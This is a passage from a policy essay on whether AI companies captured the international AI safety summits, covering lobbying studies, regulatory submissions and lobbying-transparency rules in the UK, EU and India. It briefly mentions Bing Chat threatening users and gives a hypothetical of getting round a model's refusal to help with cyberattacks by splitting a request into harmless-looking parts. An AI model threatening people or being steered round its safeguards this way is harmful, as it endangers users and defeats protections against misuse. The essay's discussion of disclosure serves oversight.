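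#### The case that developers played up extreme risk

To show that developers used warnings of extreme risk for their own ends, a critic would need evidence that the warnings changed the government's plans and that the developers privately sought particular rules that suited them, for example by costing competitors more or by drawing attention away from subjects such as copyright. Three developers had the opportunity to seek such rules when their chief executives met Sunak in May 2023. But people with no AI model to sell gave similar warnings, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who proposed a pause that would be unlikely to suit the developers.

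Wei and colleagues' interviews give this accusation little support. Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, a reason specific to early 2024. The other thought that rules would add little to the existing barrier to entry, since a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would support them more in private than in public.

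A milder version of the accusation is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want regulation to match what they already do, to avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This fits the origin of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but it would be capture only if the public lost out. Officials had, however, chosen one of the more demanding practices of the time.

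#### The case that industry promoted adoption

The trade associations' recorded requests fit the accusation about adoption much better. techUK's members wanted the Seoul discussion to go beyond the safety of advanced models, BSA and Nasscom focused on adoption and innovation in New Delhi, and business groups at the UN asked for infrastructure and access to data. None of these requests was for stricter rules on extreme risks.

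Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied how news reports described companies' behaviour around the first three summits. They listed 27 ways in which companies might capture policy, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances, 170 of them in the Reuters reports. The Reuters reports averaged about two instances each in the Bletchley and Seoul periods and about three in the Paris period.

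Almost half of the 100 articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought companies or governments were using to justify capture. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments, none of which was a warning of extreme risk. This supports the view that industry mostly wanted lighter rules, although the researchers may have overlooked such warnings if they did not regard them as attempts to justify capture.

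The count of 249 instances does not measure how much influence companies had. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any of these activities changed a policy. Their categories are very broad and include breaking existing copyright or privacy law, which may be wrong but need not influence any official. The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read every article separately, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same categories for only 21 of the 100 articles and none in common for 35.

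A critic who blames industry for the summits' shift toward adoption would still need to show that a host changed its plans because of what companies asked for. The dates and the hosts' own motives leave that in doubt. Unions and human rights groups had also asked for less emphasis on extreme risk, but for different reasons. The TUC objected to the use of algorithms to dismiss workers, while software companies want more employers to buy their products, and a host could nominally satisfy both by adding "work" to the agenda.

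Judging by the outcomes so far, the change of subject has given companies more of what they wanted than it has given the people who signed the 2023 letter. In the New Delhi commitments, companies accepted no limits on predictive policing or dismissal by algorithm.

### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups. Most worked in the United States, and the rest in the EU or the UK. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. The table lists the six most common answers.

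| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and partnerships |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems or sharing only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from the prestige of executives and technical experts |
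| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring coverage or building close ties with journalists |

Several of the experts' examples resemble what happens before a summit. One expert described companies holding workshops where they help officials decide which AI harms matter most. Another said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Others mentioned companies selectively sharing examples of responsible AI use, which is close to what techUK requested in its 2023 call for case studies.

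A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European experts thought that the largest companies may have more control over an association's decisions, which would let them speak to officials both for themselves and for the whole industry. Officials may give more weight to what these companies say through the association, because governments often defer to what looks like an industry consensus.

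Wei and colleagues counted how many experts considered a channel important, so their figures don't show how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random. The interviews covered American policy and left out ways industry's influence might do good. The researchers also warn that international institutions may work differently. The result on agenda-setting is still relevant to the summits because setting the agenda is most of what a pre-summit meeting can do.

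### Calls for more evidence

Companies can also benefit when officials have too little information. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should not wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI, because companies produce or pay for much of the evidence. Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

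Some harms leave little evidence because they are hard to measure or have not happened yet. Casper and colleagues conclude that a government that demands a very high standard of proof will neglect these harms and fail to pass the rules that could produce better evidence. They want governments to start with rules that help people find and study risks, and list 15 goals for such rules. They compare the current debate to those over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

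Casper and colleagues cite, as one example, an article in which 17 researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They point out that five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had links to companies that the article did not mention. The publishers later added a note that several of the researchers had "unlisted affiliations", but did not say what these were.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes an argument but does not measure how often AI companies use this tactic. The history of tobacco shows that calls for evidence can be dishonest, but many people make them sincerely, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who does so as one camp. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom they criticise, believe that nobody has the data to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and that governments should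 not act on speculative estimates. That is a good reason to be careful about banning a product, but a weaker reason to oppose a duty to report test results, because a mistaken reporting rule would burden companies much less than a mistaken ban.

By this standard the Bletchley summit did fairly well, since both the scientific report and the testing agreement could produce evidence. But governments relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, so a developer could withhold its least favorable results.

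### The evidence companies submit

If companies influence officials mainly through superior knowledge, we might expect their written submissions to cite a lot of research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They started with 13,698 comments that companies and others had sent to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Removing duplicates and very short comments left 2,664, of which businesses had written 709, more than any other group. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

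Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues remark that this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They found little sign that companies were using public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material.

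Self-citation was also less concentrated among businesses than the researchers had expected. More than half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 organisations accounted for 55% of the self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

However, a citation is only one kind of evidence. A developer can give officials new information without citing anything, for example by describing a failed safety test from its own laboratory, and a campaign group can cite 50 articles that officials have already read. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether officials took any notice. They also studied published comments, which companies had a reason to write carefully. The same companies' claims in closed meetings may be better or worse supported, but outsiders cannot check them.

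### Access to officials in the EU

For comparison, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. An expert at a European think tank gave this figure to Wei and colleagues, who trace it to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group has a reason to emphasise high figures, but others can check its count against the Commission's own list of meetings. Wei and colleagues also report that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

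The European figure covers meetings about AI in general and predates the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it is only indirect evidence of who shaped the code. Birhane and colleagues write that industry took part in the drafting and that the code became weaker over successive versions, until its human rights protections were optional. They base this on an article by critics of the code, so supporters might describe the changes differently.

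The industry's greater access may have weakened the EU's rules, but it did not prevent them. Companies fought to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act, but the Act covers them. A developer that signs the code must also give the EU's AI Office its safety framework, which is more than any summit has been able to require.

Industry's share of meetings is also hard to interpret, because officials writing rules for AI developers need to talk to them, and one meeting with a union may influence the rules more than ten with companies that repeat each other. But if 77% of meetings are with industry, less than a quarter are left for everyone else, including the unions and consumer groups whose members the rules are meant to protect.

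### The case for consulting companies

Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, but they write that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. If officials wanted developers to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, a developer could tell them how long the tests take, which results are reliable, and whether a later update to the model would invalidate them. Without this information, officials might write a requirement that sounds strict but has no effect.

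Industry's advice will rarely be impartial. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Officials need enough expertise to tell the two apart, so Wei and colleagues recommend spending more on technical staff in government.

Consultation also helps governments obtain promises that companies can keep. Developers will refuse to sign a promise they consider unworkable, or will sign it without intending to keep it. Agreement in advance does not guarantee that companies will follow through, and several signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have still not published a safety framework. But officials probably could not have obtained those promises without talking to the companies first.

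For many small firms, a trade association is the only realistic way to reach a minister. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources about twice as often. This suggests that associations do work that their smaller members could not afford to do alone. If governments stopped holding association roundtables because they feared capture, the largest developers would lose little, but their smaller customers would lose the chance to press for more openness.

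Finally, governments do not always grant the requests of the companies they consult. techUK's members did not get the mutual recognition of standards they requested before the Seoul summit, and research on American rule-making shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Tran and colleagues describe a study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

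Other studies that Tran and colleagues review have found that businesses do disproportionately influence final rules. A company may lose most of its arguments and still win more often than a charity that never had the chance to argue. Companies can also get what they want before the formal consultation begins. A European policy expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before officials write a first draft may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like, and that powerful companies could be more involved at that stage than anyone else.

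Governments could reduce this advantage by also inviting unions, consumer groups and academics to the earliest meetings. Switzerland did something like this with its online workshop in May 2026, before it announced its priorities for the Geneva summit.

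## What the public can find out about these meetings

How much the public can learn about a pre-summit meeting depends largely on who represented the government. If a British minister attended, the meeting should appear in a public list some months later, but if only officials attended, there may be no public record of it.

### Ministers' meetings in the UK

UK departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, giving each meeting's date and a few words on its purpose. DSIT describes Michelle Donelan's meeting of 17 October 2023 as a "techUK and DSIT joint roundtable on frontier AI safety". The entry also names the guests but gives no other detail.

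The lists are more useful for seeing which organisations met a minister. Between 20 and 30 October 2023, Jonathan Berry held 24 meetings whose stated purpose was to discuss the summit. Twenty were with companies, including xAI, Mistral, Palantir and Salesforce. The other four were with Which?, UKBlackTech, an individual named Natalie Byrom, and Connected by Data, which he met on the day it and its allies released their open letter criticising the summit. There is no public record of what any of the 24 asked for.

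Some entries are incomplete. Berry's entry for the Royal Society workshop mentions academics "across scientific disciplines" without naming them, and at least three other entries in the same return give a purpose but no organisation.

The lists also come out slowly. The return covering the techUK roundtable is dated 21 March 2024, five months after the event. DSIT (2024) last updated its return for the quarter of the Seoul summit on 28 November, six months after the summit. The government now publishes ministers' gifts and hospitality every month but still publishes their meetings quarterly, according to the Cabinet Office's *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality*.

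Fewer rules apply to officials. A separate list of meetings held by DSIT's permanent secretaries, its most senior civil servants, shows that one discussed the summit with the drug company GSK on 10 October 2023. The Cabinet Office's *business expenses, hospitality and meetings for senior officials, October to December 2025* (2026) also covers directors general and some directors, who rank below permanent secretaries. Officials below those grades, who probably do much of the drafting for a summit, can meet a developer without declaring it.

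Special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers, have to declare only their meetings with media executives. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the Prime Minister's business adviser had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. Ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls from lobbyists.

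Even with these gaps, Transparency International UK counted almost 500 AI-related lobbying contacts with British and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2025, up from 42 in 2022. Some of that growth must be because many more subjects now involve AI.

### The UK lobbying register

The UK also has a statutory register of lobbyists, but it covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients. If OpenAI hired a consultancy to approach a minister, the consultancy would normally have to register. OpenAI's own policy staff could approach the minister without registering, and trade association staff generally could too.

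The Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's ethics watchdog, heard that the register covers only 4–6% of lobbying, Wingate reported in *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*. The register also exempts consultancies below the £90,000 threshold for value added tax, so some businesses based abroad don't have to register.

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission proposed a register of all lobbying, one of 37 recommendations. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that the register would need an act of Parliament. Three months later the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed. Mondaq's *Simplification Of Government Consultation Process* warned that a separate government plan to simplify formal consultations could lead to less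 transparent lobbying in their place.

The Netherlands hopes to have a lobbying register that covers companies and trade associations by January 2029, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet presenteert eerste schetsen lobbyregister* (2026), but it would record only attempts to influence ministers. Under such a rule, companies would not have had to report their talks with Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black before the Bletchley summit, because neither man was a minister.

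### Freedom of information requests in the UK

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a British public body for information it holds, and the body should normally reply within 20 working days. The Act applies to anything techUK sent to DSIT, such as the case studies it collected from members in October 2023, but not to techUK's internal notes, because techUK is a private association.

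Section 35 of the Act allows departments to withhold information about the "formulation or development of government policy", but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Officials usually argue that they need room to discuss ideas before deciding. This argument is weaker after the decision, so a request for notes of the techUK roundtable should have a better chance now than in 2023. The department could still cite other exemptions, including those for commercial interests, international relations and personal data. It cited the personal data exemption when it refused to name the guests at the San Francisco conference.

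A freedom of information request can produce only recorded information, and the person asking needs some idea of what to look for. Transparency International UK describes a recent case where a campaign group's request revealed WhatsApp messages in which Palantir had lobbied a health minister about using its software on patients' records. Anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner.

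### India's Right to Information Act

India has no lobbying register and no legal requirement for ministers to list their meetings. MeitY, the technology ministry, voluntarily published the attendee list for its June 2025 consultations.

Indian citizens can use the Right to Information Act 2005 to request records of what the attendees said. A public authority normally has 30 days to reply. The Act covers records in any form, so if MeitY kept minutes or recordings of its online meetings, a citizen could request them. The ministry might refuse to release trade secrets or information that would harm relations with another country. Cabinet papers are also exempt, though under the Act ministers should release the reasons for a decision once the matter is complete.

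Since November 2025, Indian authorities have also been able to withhold personal information more easily. An amendment removed the part of the personal information exemption that protected disclosures connected with public activity. Officials now have stronger grounds for refusing to say who attended a meeting, although authorities can still release such information if the public interest outweighs the harm.

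### The European Commission's rules

The European Union's transparency register covers companies, trade associations, campaign groups and consultancies, whether they lobby for themselves or for clients. Senior people at the European Commission are not supposed to meet unregistered lobbyists, though registration is not strictly compulsory. In the register, companies estimate what they spend on lobbying, and non-commercial groups list their main sources of funding.

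The European Commission has to publish details of these meetings within two weeks. Until January 2025, the rule covered only commissioners, their advisers and the heads of departments. It now covers all the Commission's managers, and the Commission must also publish minutes. If the UK had followed the two-week rule in 2023, it would have published the guest list for techUK's roundtable by 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

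The EU's disclosure rules do not cover chance encounters or meetings with junior staff, and minutes can be too brief to be useful. The rules also apply only to EU institutions, so they did not require France to publish anything about its preparations for the Paris summit.

### A checklist of eight consultations

The table shows what is public about eight of the main consultations. "None known" means that no such document appears to be public.

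| Consultation | Announced | Attendee list | Agenda | Written submissions | Summary | Views attributed | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| techUK roundtable, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, months later | Topics | Unclear | Merged with other events | No | One paragraph |
| Talks with developers, 2023 | Yes | Ministers' meetings only | Headings for safety policies | Safety policies | None known | In the policies | None known |
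| techUK event, May 2024 | Unclear | Panel named | Unclear | None known | Yes, by techUK | No | None known |
| San Francisco conference, November 2024 | Yes | No | Topics | Unclear | None known | No | None known |
| techUK webinar, February 2025 | To members | None known | Topics | None known | None known | No | None known |
| Indian online meetings, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Citizens' comments | None known | Citizens' comments only | None known |
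| Zürich workshop, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Themes only | Yes | No | None known |
| UN call for views, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Questions | Some, by their authors | Unclear | In those submissions | General statement |

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK published the themes of its consultations without naming the participants. It named them months later in a separate document. India named participants but appears to have published no record of what companies said. Comments on MyGov, the Indian government's citizen engagement site, appear under user names, but they come from individual members of the public.

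Government responses are the weakest part of the record. In its summary of the 2023 events, the UK government included one paragraph of "next steps", mostly about the summit, the AI taskforce and the new AI Safety Institute. It did not respond to what participants had said about open-source models, technical standards or the cost of regulation for small firms.

### Proposals for more openness

#### Attendee lists and funding

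Publishing a full attendee list is the easiest reform, because the organiser already has one. Listing organisations rather than individuals avoids most privacy problems. How soon the list is published also matters. Under the Ethics and Integrity Commission's proposals, departments would submit their lists every month and the government would publish them within a further two months. On that timetable, the list for the techUK roundtable could still have appeared in January 2024, two months after the summit that the roundtable was meant to inform.

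Some politicians object to wider disclosure. In a House of Lords debate on a bill to register in-house lobbyists, the Conservative Baroness Finn said it would place "a huge administrative burden on business" and could discourage companies and charities from speaking freely to ministers, according to Nation.Cymru's *Proposed law would shine ‘sunlight’ on UK Government lobbying*. The bill's sponsor, Baroness Hayter, had already responded to such worries by saying that a "bit of sunlight will do no one any harm". Finn's concern about paperwork has some merit for a register that every lobbyist must fill in, but it hardly applies to a guest list that the host publishes.

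The commission also wants lobbyists to declare how their organisations are funded, as Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) explains. If a trade association claimed to speak for a thousand firms, a declaration could show how much of its income came from a few large developers. Declarations would also help readers judge academics and think tanks whose links to industry are not obvious. Small groups would need time to prepare them, and some might lose donors who value their privacy. The commission suggests lower register fees for smaller organisations, but that would not reduce their paperwork. Readers might also dismiss a good argument because of who funded it.

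#### Written submissions

Publishing submissions would let outsiders check a government's summary against what people wrote, and let competitors and campaigners correct false claims. Someone would first have to remove trade secrets and personal details, which could take weeks if there were many submissions. Companies would also write with the public in mind, so a developer that might have told officials which safety tests it found unreliable could instead send a general statement about its commitment to responsible AI.

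#### Balanced invitations

Transparency International UK found that 63% of 103 AI-related meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament since 2022 promoted using AI or building infrastructure for it. Only 9% discussed the risks of AI. The organisation campaigns on lobbying and classified the meetings itself, but reclassifying a few disputed cases would not close the gap.

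Spotlight on Corruption reports that 92% of meetings at the UK's business department under the previous government were with corporations and 2% were with civil society. Dealing with companies is that department's job, so a similar ratio would be harder to justify at a department preparing a summit on AI safety.

A host can invite more unions, consumer groups and academics without any new law. But it may have to pay for their travel, and in a meeting of 20 people each extra guest takes a place from somebody who might know more about testing models. The host would also decide which groups represent the public. Spotlight on Corruption suggests citizens' assemblies as another way to involve people, though their members would need time to learn about a subject as technical as frontier AI.

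#### A note of what changed

The most useful document for judging industry's influence would be a list of its main requests, with the date of each, whether the host accepted it, and why. The dates matter because officials may be tempted to credit a consultation with something they had already planned, such as the 2023 review of the evidence on AI's risks.

Writing such a note would take up officials' time when they have least to spare. It could also damage relations with other governments if it revealed that one of them had blocked a proposal. Officials could avoid both problems by publishing the note after the summit and leaving out other countries' positions.

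### What companies might stop saying

The greatest drawback of openness is that companies may say less about their models' weaknesses. Suppose a developer has found that users can get round its model's refusal to help with cyberattacks by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. Officials would want to know, but if the developer expects its remarks to become public within two weeks, it has good reasons to keep quiet, because attackers could copy the method and competitors could mention it to customers.

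Companies may be less willing to tell governments about dangerous flaws if the details of meetings are published. This is a strong argument for confidentiality when a developer meets privately with officials who test models, but a much weaker one for a roundtable with more than 100 organisations, where a company would be revealing the flaws to its competitors anyway. Governments could therefore publish far more about association roundtables without losing much information about dangerous flaws.

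Delaying the release of sensitive details would help with the private meetings. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a fault before they publish it. A host government could do the same with a weakness in a model, naming the company and the general subject at once and releasing the details after the developer had fixed the problem. Some details might have to stay secret permanently, especially for models that people have already downloaded. Someone other than the developer should decide what to withhold, because a developer could cite security to hide anything embarrassing. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge to make these decisions, but it depends on developers for access to their models.

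Partial publication is another option. A law that Gibraltar passed in 2026 requires public bodies to publish records of official meetings, including who attended and in what capacity, the formal decisions and the actions assigned, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *Conflicts of interest legislation passed by Govt majority*. The law allows redactions in the public interest. Because such a record would not show who argued for what, people could still speak freely, but the public would learn little about influence. The organisers of a partly closed event can also publish a report on it, as Carnegie India did with its *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

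As a workable compromise, a summit's host could publish the agenda and the list of organisations within two weeks, and later a summary that labels each view by type of organisation, such as model developer, business customer or trade union. Readers could then see whether the request for voluntary rules came from the firms those rules would cover. The labels would protect speakers' identities at a large roundtable, but they could reveal who said what if only one or two developers attended. The host would then need to use broader labels or wait longer before publishing the summary. Participants would also have to agree to the labels beforehand, since many would otherwise expect the Chatham House Rule to keep their affiliations private.
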